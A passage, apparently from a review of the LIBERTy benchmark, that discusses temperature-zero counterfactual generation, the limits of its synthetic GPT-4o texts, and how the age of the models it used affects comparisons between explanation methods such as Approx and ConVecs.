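The two views agree about LIBERTy's texts because there is no sampling noise to preserve at temperature zero. They would differ if the texts were sampled. Toker and colleagues reject sampling because the original and the counterfactual would then differ in unrecorded noise. As an alternative, they mention generating several counterfactuals and averaging the effects, which would also reduce the influence of chance additions such as the applicant's leadership experience.

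### Synthetic texts and older models

All of LIBERTy's texts are synthetic. Toker and colleagues expect this to matter less as language models write more of the texts that classifiers process. But job applicants and patients who write for themselves may leave out facts, contradict themselves or mention a concept only indirectly. LIBERTy's prompts required GPT-4o to include every concept explicitly, which makes the concepts easier to detect. The concept classifiers were 90% to 96% accurate after training on only 500 texts, which probably helps Approx and ConVecs.

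The language models in the study all date from 2024 or earlier. This affects the findings about particular explained models and also the comparison between methods, because the quality of the rewrites depends on the model that produces them. A current model might follow the causal instructions more reliably than Gemini 1.5 Pro and change less of the surrounding text. Approx would not benefit in the same way, because its accuracy depends on the available candidates and the concept classifiers.
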